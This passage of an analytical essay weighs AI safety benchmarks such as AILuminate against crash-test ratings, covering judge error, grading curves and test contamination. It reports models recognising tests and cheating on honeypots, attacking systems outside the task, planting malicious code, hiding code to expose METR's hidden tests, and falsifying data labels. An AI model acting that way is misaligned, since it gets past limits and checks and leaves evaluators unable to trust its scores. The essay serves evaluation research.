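MLCommons keeps the exact models in its judge secret. This makes sense, because a developer with a copy of the judge could use it to filter a chatbot's responses and get a perfect score for a system that was not perfectly safe. But the secrecy also means outsiders can't measure how often the judge is wrong. IIHS, by contrast, publishes the formula for its head injury score, so anyone with the sensor data can repeat the calculation.

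Ghosh and colleagues consider the judge's mistakes the largest source of error they have observed. They designed the judge to miss as few violations as possible, and as a result it has a high rate of false alarms, in which it marks an acceptable response as a violation. But they also report, in their checklist of precautions, that the judge reliably achieves a low rate of false alarms. The first account is more believable, because a judge that rarely misses a violation will usually flag some harmless responses too.

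Human labels also have limits. MLCommons commissioned a Stanford psychiatry group to review responses about suicide and self-harm, reasoning that experts would notice unacceptable responses that ordinary raters miss.

### From a violation rate to a grade

MLCommons divides a model's violation rate by that of a reference system and converts the ratio into a grade:

| Grade | Violation rate |
|---|---|
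| Excellent | 0.1 percent or less, whatever the reference scores |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference's rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference's rate |

MLCommons sets the reference using the two best-scoring models that anyone can download and that have fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It takes the higher of their two violation rates. This guarantees that at least two freely available models earn a Good or better, so MLCommons is partly grading on a curve. When small models improve, other models have to meet a stricter standard. A chatbot with an unchanged violation rate could therefore be Good one year and Fair the next, whereas a car's head injury score of 600 is acceptable however other cars perform.

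The meaning of the grade "Good" is also unclear. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes it in one answer as a competitive level of safety for current chatbots and in another as the minimum acceptable level. A rating program would use the word in the first sense and a legal standard in the second, and a company that buys chatbots needs to know which sense applies.

The overall grade counts every violation equally across all 12 categories. A model that broke the rules on 11 of the 1,000 weapons prompts and on nothing else would have a violation rate of 0.09 percent and an overall grade of Excellent. At IIHS, by contrast, a poor grade for the head or chest is enough to make a car's overall rating poor. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each category, which is the better place to start for anyone worried about a particular harm.

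False alarms affect the grades too. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the problem largely cancels out because the same judge also scores the reference, but it seems to cancel only in part. Suppose the judge misses 10 percent of real violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of acceptable responses, and the reference truly breaks the rules on 2 percent of prompts. The reference's measured violation rate is then 3.8 percent.

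| True violation rate | Grade the model deserves | Measured rate | Ratio to the reference | Grade it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Excellent | 2.0% | 0.53 | Good |
| 0.8% | Very Good | 2.7% | 0.72 | Good |
| 6.5% | Poor | 7.7% | 2.05 | Fair |

False alarms add a similar amount to every model's rate, which pulls the ratios toward 1 and the grades toward the middle. The real judge must be more accurate than this one, since some systems have earned a Very Good. But no system in the first English results earned an Excellent, and a model that never broke a rule would still miss that grade if the judge wrongly flagged even 0.2 percent of its responses.

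### Who has been graded

In September 2025, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* listed English grades for 15 systems. For most developers, MLCommons tested a leading model and a smaller, cheaper one.

| Developer | Larger system | Smaller system |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: Very Good | Claude 3.5 Haiku: Very Good |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: Good | GPT-4o mini: Good |
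| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro: Good | Gemma 2 9B: Very Good |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B: Good | Llama 3.1 8B: Good |
| Microsoft | Phi 3.5 MoE: Very Good | Phi 3.5 Mini: Good |
| Mistral | Mistral Large: Fair | Ministral 8B: Fair |
| Mistral, with a filter on responses | Mistral Large: Good | Ministral 8B: Good |

The fifteenth, OLMo 7B, comes from a nonprofit that publishes its training data. MLCommons included it as a control because its makers had done less to make it safe, and it was the only system graded Poor. That result is reassuring, because we learn little about a model from a test on which every model does well.

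MLCommons grades whole systems, not just models. Adding a filter raised both Mistral systems from Fair to Good with no change to the models. A company that installs Mistral Large without the filter doesn't get the system that was graded Good, much as buyers of the extended-cab F-150 didn't get the crew cab's steel.

All 15 are 2024 models, and developers have replaced most of them, so a buyer in late 2026 would learn little from the list about the chatbots now on sale. The total of 109 models is less useful than it could be because MLCommons hides the models' names in drafts such as its early Chinese test, whose results page lists entries like "SUT 15" (MLCommons).

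Developers can also keep their models out of the results. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that met the requirements but were left out because the companies either prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to omit the results. Carmakers can't keep their cars out of IIHS tests this way, because IIHS buys the cars from dealers. Companies that expect a bad grade have the most reason to refuse, so the published grades may be better than those of chatbots overall.

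Grades can also differ between editions. Gemma 2 9B was Very Good in English and Good in French, while Mistral Large with its filter was Good in English and Very Good in French. Stanford HAI's 2026 report lists Mistral Large as Very Good in English, perhaps from a later run, since MLCommons updates its results when problems arise. A grade quoted without its language, version and date is hard to interpret.

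### What 210 safety benchmarks measure

AILuminate shares most of its limits with other tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks, or standard tests, whether or not several developers share them. The reviewers sorted the tests by hand and say their counts are rough.

| Feature | Number of benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
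| Use a fixed set of items | 186 | 89% |
| Test only risks that the makers had defined in advance | 170 | 81% |
| Reduce safety mainly to pass or fail | 166 | 79% |
| Test single exchanges instead of conversations | 143 | 68% |
| State which risks they leave out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 | 17% |

Of the 36 test suites that distinguish levels of severity, only 14 give a principled reason for their scale. In a pass-or-fail count, a mildly rude reply and working instructions for a weapon each count as one violation. IIHS's demerits at least give more weight to deadly injuries.

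A fixed set of items is a less serious fault than the review suggests, because scores are comparable only if every model gets the same items. A fixed set becomes a problem when the operator never runs anything else.

The review's ten recommendations fall into three groups. To cover more risks, Yu and colleagues want benchmark makers to state their blind spots, search for unknown failures, and test for known weaknesses of AI systems, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data. To measure risk better, makers should account for how common each kind of request is, justify their severity scales, and report uncertainty. They should also define what they mean by safety, record the exact versions of models and judges, draw on real conversations, and revise their tests with the people affected.

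The advice about how common requests are makes the most difference to how to interpret a score. For each category, Yu and colleagues multiplied the share of harmful prompts that Claude 3 Haiku had not refused in a published test by the share of real chatbot queries in that category. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Category | Prompts not refused | Share of real queries | Expected unrefused requests per million queries |
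|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The paper gives figures of about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, which don't follow from its inputs and may be swapped. The correct figures support its argument more strongly. On the refusal test, sexual content looks about seven times as bad as self-harm, but the expected number of unrefused requests is about 800 times as high. Neither comparison accounts for severity, and one bad answer about self-harm could do more damage than thousands of explicit stories.

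Weighting by use can also mislead. Yu and colleagues tested current chatbots on invented conversations with American teenagers about mental health. For conversations about suicide attempts that led to injury, they estimated that the total potential harm from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, although both models fell below the threshold for a good response in 12.5 percent of cases. The totals differed because they assumed that the OpenAI model's platform had 59 percent of users and Anthropic's 3 percent. Per conversation, the estimated harm was lower for GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 0.34, than for Claude Sonnet 5, at about 0.52. The total is useful to a health agency deciding where to act first, but a parent choosing between the two chatbots needs the rate per conversation. Kahane dealt with the same difference when he compared drivers in the same crash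 instead of using deaths per registered car.

### Looking for models designed to the test

In its rules, MLCommons discourages methods that raise a score without making the system correspondingly safer, such as studying the hazard categories and tuning a model to refuse those topics. A company can't advertise a result for a system whose filters or instructions differ from the tested version. Even accidental violations can lead to a permanent ban.

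Enforcement relies on technical checks that MLCommons doesn't describe and on periodic declarations from the developers. Many of the companies MLCommons grades, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also have staff in the working group behind the suite. MLCommons writes that there is "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat, but Daihatsu's staff falsified tests to meet a deadline, so a short-term incentive can be enough.

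Developers can also gain an advantage unintentionally if test prompts end up in a model's training text. The 1,200 published prompts are on the internet, where other sites can copy them. MLCommons also has to send the hidden prompts to a developer's servers when it tests a model that runs there. If the developer keeps a record of those prompts and later trains on its records, the next model's training text will include part of the official test. MLCommons warns that a model can then learn to handle those prompts well without becoming safer to the same degree.

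MLCommons takes some precautions against developers training models on its prompts, but not others. Ghosh and colleagues' checklist shows that the license for the practice prompts forbids training on them, but developers don't sign an agreement not to, and MLCommons doesn't search the internet for leaked items. It does keep reserve prompts, which it can add to the official set to see whether models do worse on them.

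Comparing a model's results on the practice and official prompts is a better check for overfitting than most suites have. MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool, so neither should be harder. If a model's true rate of breaking the rules is 2 percent, its rates on two sets of 12,000 prompts should differ by less than about 0.35 points 95 percent of the time. A model that scores 1 percent on the practice set and 2 percent on the official set has almost certainly benefited from the practice prompts. But developers can't publish practice scores under MLCommons' name, and buyers see only the official grade. Publishing both rates would take little work and would show readers how much each developer had fitted its model to the practice set.

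If a model's rates on the practice and hidden prompts match, the developer may still have designed to the test. Both sets come from the same suppliers, follow the same rules and imitate the same two kinds of user, so a developer could train a model on the suite's style without memorizing any items, and the model would do equally well on both. Comparing them is like crashing a second RAV4 on the driver's side. IIHS had to hit the other front corner to find the RAV4's weakness. Finding a chatbot's weaknesses similarly requires new items from people who didn't write the old ones.

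A much harsher test is less informative about whether developers tuned their models to the ordinary test. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, prompts written to get around safeguards lowered the grades of 35 of 39 unnamed systems. Deliberate attacks are a real danger, but these prompts are harder as well as different, so the drop doesn't show such tuning.

### Reading a gap between public and new items

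Suppose an operator has 1,000 public items and writes 1,000 new ones on the same hazards. A model breaks the rules on 10 of the public items, or 1 percent, and on 40 of the new ones, or 4 percent. The gap is 3 points. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation, is

√(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 1,000 + 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0070, or 0.7 points

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 1.6 to 4.4 points, so chance in the choice of items is a poor explanation for the gap. If training on the public items explained the whole gap, and the model always behaved well on items it had seen, it would need to have seen 75 percent of the public items.

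The interval is valid only if the items are independent, and often they aren't. AILuminate's suppliers could write some prompts as variations on a single starting prompt, and a model that fails one variation will probably fail others. In the extreme case, 1,000 items might be 200 groups of five, with the model passing or failing all five together. The standard error would then be more than twice as large, and the interval would run from about 0 to 6 points, so chance could just barely explain the gap. Operators should report the number of distinct starting prompts as well as the total number of prompts.

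The new items may simply be harder. To check, the operator can run both sets on a control model that finished training before the public items came out.

| Control model, public items | Control model, new items | What it suggests about the tested model |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | The sets are equally hard, so its low public rate probably comes from exposure to the items |
| 1% | 4% | The new items are harder, which can explain the whole gap |
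| 2% | 4% | The new items are about twice as hard, so it should have risen from 1 to 2 percent, and the other 2 points need another explanation |

One control model isn't enough, because some models do worse than others on certain kinds of prompt. Five or six older models from different developers would give a much more reliable comparison.

The judge could also be responsible for the gap. MLCommons trained AILuminate's judge partly on responses to practice prompts, so it may be less accurate on responses to unfamiliar ones. If it wrongly flagged 3 percent more of the responses to new items, that alone would create the gap. The operator can check this with little work by having people read the 50 flagged responses, along with a sample of the others in case the judge missed violations.

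Differences in the model's behavior during testing could also explain the gap. The operator may have used different settings for the two runs, or the developer may have updated the model between them without changing its name. The model may also have recognized the public items as a test, or reacted to small differences in wording. Mixing the two sets together and running them on the same day with the same settings removes the first two problems. If a gap of 3 points remains after all these checks, the public score makes the model look about four times safer than it is on similar requests it hasn't seen.

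### Whether a safety score is a capability score

A safety score might also go up only because models are becoming more capable. A more capable model is better at understanding rules and recognizing harmful requests, so it might score well without any particular safety work. If that were the main reason for good scores, a suite would mostly measure what capability tests already measure.

AILuminate's English grades don't fit this explanation well. For four of the six developers with two models on the list, the larger and smaller models earned the same grade. Microsoft's larger model did better than its smaller one, and Google's did worse. Anthropic's small model did better than OpenAI's large one. The developer seems to matter more than model size, which suggests that the grades reflect how much work each company did on safety. But size is only a rough guide to capability, and each grade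 covers a wide range of violation rates. MLCommons also selects its reference from among the best small models, so some small models would be expected to do well.

Stanford HAI describes a similar result from a 2024 comparison of 11 models by Cecchini and colleagues. GPT-4 was the most accurate, but Llama 2 7B, a much smaller model, was the best at avoiding toxic responses, scoring 0.98 out of 1. Mixtral 8x7B scored 0.42 on the same measure, though it was among the better models on robustness, which measures how steady a model is when its input changes.

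Comparing models from different years is less useful. In HELM Safety, models from 2023 score lower than later ones. But developers improved both capability and safety training over that time, so the two would rise together even if neither affected the other. Comparing models released within a few months of each other, as AILuminate's first results did, avoids most of this problem.

Low capability can also produce a good safety score. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-2, an early model, is safer than GPT-5 in one respect only because it can't produce a weapon design at all. MLCommons saw something similar in a pilot test that combined images with text in four hazard categories. Commercial systems gave unsafe responses less than 1 percent of the time and open ones up to 14 percent, but some open systems seemed "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the request. A more capable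 version might understand the request and comply.

AILuminate's overall grade doesn't separate these cases, because it counts only violations. MLCommons acknowledges that a system could pass by producing nothing useful, but considers this unlikely. HELM Safety includes harmless questions, but an operator could go further by pairing each dangerous question with a harmless one on the same subject. A model that refuses the dangerous question and answers the harmless one correctly probably understood both.

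## Judging how far the crash-test comparison holds for AI

It is hard to say whether even a well-run suite would do for AI models what crash ratings did for cars. People who expect it to are relying on an argument from precedent, which has four premises:

1. When all products take the same test under the same rules, buyers can compare the scores.
2. Manufacturers improve their products more in the tested conditions than in others.
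3. Untested conditions therefore hide weaknesses, even in products with top scores.
4. New tests drawn from field data expose those weaknesses, and manufacturers then reduce them.

The history of the small overlap test supports all four for cars. Yu and colleagues reason similarly when they criticize AI safety benchmarks for overlooking decades of work on measuring and reducing risk in other fields.

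### The four premises applied to AI

An operator can compare AI models in a formal sense by giving each one the same prompts and the same judge, but it is hard to know what the shared score measures. *Safetywashing* (2024) analyzed safety benchmarks across dozens of models and found that many of the scores closely track general capability and the amount of computing used in training. On such a benchmark, a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety. AILuminate's grades didn't follow model size, so the problem varies from suite to suite.

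The evidence that developers tune models to shared safety suites is thinner than the evidence about carmakers, mostly because operators don't publish the comparisons that would show it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by peralice (2026), offers one hint. On a set of honeypots, which are tests that plant a tempting way to cheat, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that it exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does. That impression is based on one task and a couple of days' work, and it doesn't show that Anthropic trained for the honeypots.

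Hidden weaknesses and new tests are easier to document. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while working on difficult hacking exercises. OpenAI then built a honeypot from the same family of exercises, with a second copy of the prize in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4 percent of runs without its usual safeguards, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. OpenAI says it didn't build training scenarios to match this test, though its training penalizes cheating in other tasks.

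Astra scored zero on the honeypot but not on a similar test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave it simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, such as slipping harmful code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled the internet out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The 12 percent looks a lot like the RAV4's passenger-side result, but the honeypot and the UK AISI exercises differ in several ways, so nobody can say which difference mattered.

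The small overlap test and OpenAI's honeypot both came from field data. IIHS took three years to get from its 2009 crash study to its first small overlap ratings, while OpenAI had its honeypot within about two months of the attack. But nobody has checked scores on a shared AI safety suite against real-world outcomes, as Kahane and Farmer did for crash tests, so it's unknown whether models with better scores cause less harm.

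### The objection that AI has no crash physics

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), computer scientists and legal scholars at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that the comparison with cars is fundamentally flawed. They criticize regulation that would approve AI systems for release based on good test results.

Critics of the comparison argue that a crash test offers a guarantee because engineers have a theory of what causes the result. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h (62 mph) should withstand one at any lower speed. AI models make decisions using billions of learned correlations, and nobody knows which features of a prompt matter. Models often solve a benchmark through accidental patterns in its data without being able to do the underlying task. The critics conclude that a good score doesn't guarantee how a model will behave on prompts outside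 the test, and that a regulator who relied on it would certify unsafe systems.

To show how fragile scores are, the researchers took 10 requests from each of 16 categories in AIR-Bench, a collection of 5,694 dangerous prompts based on government rules and company policies. They wrote each of the 160 requests in 20 ways, keeping its meaning and changing only the formatting and the instructions around it, sometimes by no more than capital letters or a punctuation mark. They ran every version on 11 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which produced 35,200 responses. An automated judge scored each response from 0 to 1, with 1 for a proper refusal.

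For most models, the scores for the best and worst wordings were at least 5 percentage points apart, and for Mixtral 8x7B they were 20 points apart. In one example, Llama 3 8B refused a request for suicide methods after one introductory sentence but answered it after another with the same meaning.

The 5-point figure is less striking than it looks because the experiment collected only one response per model for each wording of each request, and the range between the best and worst of 20 scores can be wide by chance. Suppose a model refuses 16 of the 160 requests about half the time regardless of wording, and always treats the other 144 the same way. Its score would then vary from wording to wording with a standard deviation of about 1.25 points, and the typical range across 20 wordings would be 4.7 points, even though wording had no effect.

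Chance can't explain Mixtral's result as easily, because the typical range would be about 15 points even if a model decided all 160 requests by coin toss. The paper also reports that, for the median model, 11 of 45 pairwise comparisons differed significantly, when chance alone would produce about two. (The paper doesn't explain why there are 45 comparisons, when twenty wordings make 190 pairs.) So wording matters, probably a lot for some models and not much for others. All 11 models were fairly small ones that anyone can download, and developers of larger commercial models may have done more to prevent these differences.

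### How much crash physics guarantees

Physics gave car buyers much less assurance than Stanovsky and colleagues assume. Their example changes only the speed. When IIHS kept the speed at 40 mph and reduced the overlap from 40 to 25 percent, eight of the first 11 cars were rated marginal or poor, although nearly every new car had a good rating at 40 percent. The same physics applied to both tests, but a buyer couldn't infer one score from the other.

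Even in the speed example, a car that passes the fast test with one dummy may not protect everybody at lower speeds, which is why Euro NCAP added its slower full-width crash test.

But theory did help engineers decide where to look, in a way that AI testers can't yet match. Anyone who knew where a car's frame rails sit could suspect that its corners were vulnerable, as Volvo did long before IIHS tested them. A frontal crash can also be described by a short list of conditions, such as speed, angle, overlap, the object and the occupant, so a tester can work out which untested crashes are close to the tested one. Nobody has such a list for prompts, where even a change in capitalization can matter more than a complete change of subject. OpenAI wants its models to behave well across "far more situations than we can ever test", according to a statement quoted in РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила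 слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026).

The objection is much stronger against a legal approval than against a rating, because an approval implies that the product is safe enough, which requires some assurance about untested conditions. A rating only has to show which product is likely to do better. Kahane's thigh readings predicted deaths and would have been useful to a buyer, even though he didn't fully understand why they predicted deaths. Researchers could likewise find out whether an AI safety score predicts harm, even without a theory of how models work.

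Stanovsky and colleagues would replace test-based approval with two tiers. In high-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and legal decisions, a human expert would have to stay involved, and auditors would look at real outputs instead of test scores. Lower-risk uses, such as summarizing text or generating images, would carry warnings and disclaimers, much as American law requires labels on hazardous household products.

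The first tier is sensible and resembles checking field data. However, the proposal sorts applications, while the failures in the experiment came from general-purpose models. A chatbot used to summarize documents may later be asked about suicide, and a disclaimer seems a weak response. The tiers also wouldn't help a company choose between two chatbots.

### Whether a model can recognize a test

Unlike a car, an AI model can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. They measure it by asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test, searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or looking for signs of this awareness in its internal activity.

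In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models about 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They measured the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. They also review earlier measurements, including one by Needham and colleagues that used the same measure.

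| Year | Models | What researchers looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Nine leading models (Needham) | Answers about 1,000 transcripts | Up to 0.83, and 0.95 for transcripts of agents |
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning in tests for deceptive scheming | Mentioned being tested in up to a third of runs |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reasoning at different stages of training | Mentions rose from 20% to 80% |
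| 2026 | 12 models (Li) | Answers about 746 transcripts | 0.76 to 0.89 |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Reasoning in tests by Apollo Research | Mentions in 41.1% or 50.6% of runs, depending on how long the model reasoned |

The transcripts and questions changed between 2025 and 2026, so comparing the 0.83 with the 0.89 doesn't measure growth in awareness. Better evidence is that the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families Li and colleagues tested. Scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google and from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

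These figures could be too high or too low. Li and colleagues treat theirs as an upper bound, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to notice one unprompted. But they also assume that models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. Their real-use transcripts came from public sources and may not resemble any company's traffic.

Remarks in a model's reasoning probably understate its awareness of being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose internal activity they could read. In every model, a simple formula applied to that activity separated test prompts from real ones better than chance, yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses gave no sign of awareness. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, had found a similar internal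 distinction in models not trained to make it.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that in most of its safety tests, a model called Beam mentioned being tested about as often as in ordinary use. It also notes that a model that doesn't mention being tested may still be aware of it, so low counts of such remarks are only mildly reassuring.

### Whether recognizing a test changes the score

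The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it notices it is being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that supports this. When researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its remarks about being tested, the model became more likely to misbehave in some honeypots.

A model's score could improve just because the model gets better at recognizing tests. Suppose a model breaks the rules on 1 percent of the prompts it classifies as tests and 10 percent of those it classifies as real. If it recognizes 90 percent of a suite's items as tests, its violation rate on the suite is 1.9 percent. If the next version recognizes 98 percent and is otherwise identical, the rate falls to about 1.2 percent, although users are no safer.

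In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested whether agents respect warnings and restrictions, then compared the results with similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the test, the opposite of the usual worry that models behave better when tested. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones.

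The researchers argue that a model's guess about the purpose of a test matters more than whether it notices the test. Of the runs that correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, 61.3 percent succeeded, compared with 22.8 percent of those that took the warning to be a malicious instruction the model should resist. Telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, while telling them the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The researchers caution that they matched test cases to real ones only roughly and tested only six models.

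In the LessWrong post, the author added one line describing a honeypot as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. This seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's explanation but may fit it, because the line revealed what the benchmark measures as well as that it was a benchmark.

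An operator therefore can't correct for test awareness by lowering every score a little, because the error can go either way and can differ between two models on the same list. Apollo Research, which found the high rates for Astra, had only three days for its tests. It concluded that its low counts of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, a caveat that crash testers rarely have to attach to a good result.

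### When the score depends on how testers count cheating

A model can also attack the test itself. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on programming tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR sets over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, called its 50 percent time horizon. The time horizon measures capability, not safety, but the same problem would affect any suite in which models use tools.

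METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts such runs:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
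|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these numbers robust. The usual rule is right for a buyer who wants work done without cheating. Someone worried about what a model could do if nobody stopped it has reason to look at the other rows, since finding a hidden answer also takes skill. A suite could report cheating as a separate result, much as IIHS grades dummy movement separately from the sensor readings.

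METR also found the visible misbehavior reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would notice worse misbehavior. METR would worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to evade detection. This reasoning is uncomfortable for a rating program, where fewer failures should mean improvement. METR thinks that distinguishing real improvement from evasion takes deep access to a company's internal systems. OpenAI also had to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

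### Changing models and hostile users

An AI score can go out of date in days, whereas the F-150's poor rating held for seven model years. The LessWrong post reported that telling models about a test doesn't stop them from cheating, and results from Fable 5.2 contradicted this four days later. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may not match those it published at launch, because they may come from later versions of the models. Within three weeks of releasing Astra's system card, OpenAI had also corrected one set of scores because a test had been misconfigured, and had updated some of its alignment tests.

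Frequent updates make an AI model's test scores harder to check against field data. Kahane could collect years of collisions involving one car design because the design stayed the same. If a chatbot changes every few weeks under the same name, researchers may never gather enough incidents for any one version, and combining versions would blur the difference the score was supposed to predict.

AI misuse also differs from car crashes because people who want a chatbot's help with a crime look for whatever its developer has overlooked. A new test may therefore partly move the harm elsewhere instead of reducing it, whereas strengthening the left corner of cars didn't cause more collisions on the right.

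Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of working, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The security company Gray Swan allows for this in a test of malicious instructions planted in material that an agent reads. Across 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that an attack succeeded was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for Sol. Anthropic argues in a paper, described in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that single prompts and refusal rates may miss how models behave as a conversation develops. For example, a user may get a harmful answer by gradually changing the context.

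### Incidents without a count of use

Field data on cars combine a count of harm with a count of exposure, such as miles, registered vehicles or crashes. Public information about AI incidents usually includes only the harm. Suppose news reports link 40 harmful conversations to one chatbot and 10 to another. If the first had 20 times as many conversations, its rate of reported harm is a fifth of the second's. Only the companies know how many conversations there were, and they have little reason to publish the figure by topic and model version.

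Records of harm are also less complete for AI than for cars. A fatal crash leaves a wreck and a police report, but a chatbot's bad medical advice may go unnoticed, even by the person who followed it. Companies have begun using AI agents to search for their own models' failures, and OpenAI's agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. But the results depend on how much access and computing power the agents have, so they can't show how common the failures are in real use.

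The closest approximation of a crash study so far is OpenAI's study of its own employees' work with Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks, removed the final turn from each conversation, and had both Astra and Sol write a new one. A monitoring model then rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4. It flagged misbehavior at level 3 or higher, such as deleting stored data without asking, 34 times for Astra (0.063 percent of tasks) and 73 times for Sol (0.135 percent), a difference too large to attribute to chance.

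Like Kahane's head-on collisions, this design rules out users' habits as an explanation for the gap, because both models faced identical situations. It also counts exposure. Its main weakness is that another AI model simulated the software tools' responses. When a judge had to pick the real run out of a pair, it picked the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, fairly close to the 50 percent expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

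Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6 percent of these runs and Sol's in 2.8 percent, but Astra still had about 57 percent fewer flags when every case with such remarks was left out. A more serious problem is that the monitor judged misbehavior from the models' written reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to include incriminating information, so some of the apparent improvement may come from misbehavior that the monitor missed. OpenAI also ran the study on its own models and its staff's tasks, and it says the results indicate more about use inside the company than outside it.

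### Tests that cost little to repeat

AI testers have a large advantage over IIHS because they can run a test thousands of times. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task and found that the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 percent. At that rate, a 100-run test would have had an 84 percent chance of finding no falsified labels. Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so a small test was enough for that model.

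Testers can also change one feature at a time, as Mueller did when she crashed the other corner of seven SUVs. UK AISI did this when it reworded the instructions about internet access, and Stanovsky and colleagues did it across 35,200 responses. A suite's operator could address the fragility they describe by running each request in 20 wordings and publishing the range, so that buyers would know how much to trust the average.

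Old AI models are also easier to retest than old cars, if the developer still offers them. When METR (2026) revised its set of programming tasks in January, it ran older models on the new set. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The models had not changed, so METR could attribute the shifts to the test.

But long agent tasks are expensive to run, so the LessWrong author could afford to try only one change of wording on Fable 5.2. Repeating a test also can't help if it leaves out the conditions that trigger the behavior. Ten thousand more runs of OpenAI's honeypot would have measured Astra's rate on that test more precisely, but UK AISI found the malicious behavior by setting up a different exercise.

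## Revising a shared AI safety test suite

The operator of a shared suite has to keep adding tests, as UK AISI did for Astra, or developers will get better at the old items while new kinds of failure go unmeasured. Shared safety suites are too new to have much revision history, so the best evidence comes from three capability tests that had problems in the first half of 2026.

### Three tests that needed repair

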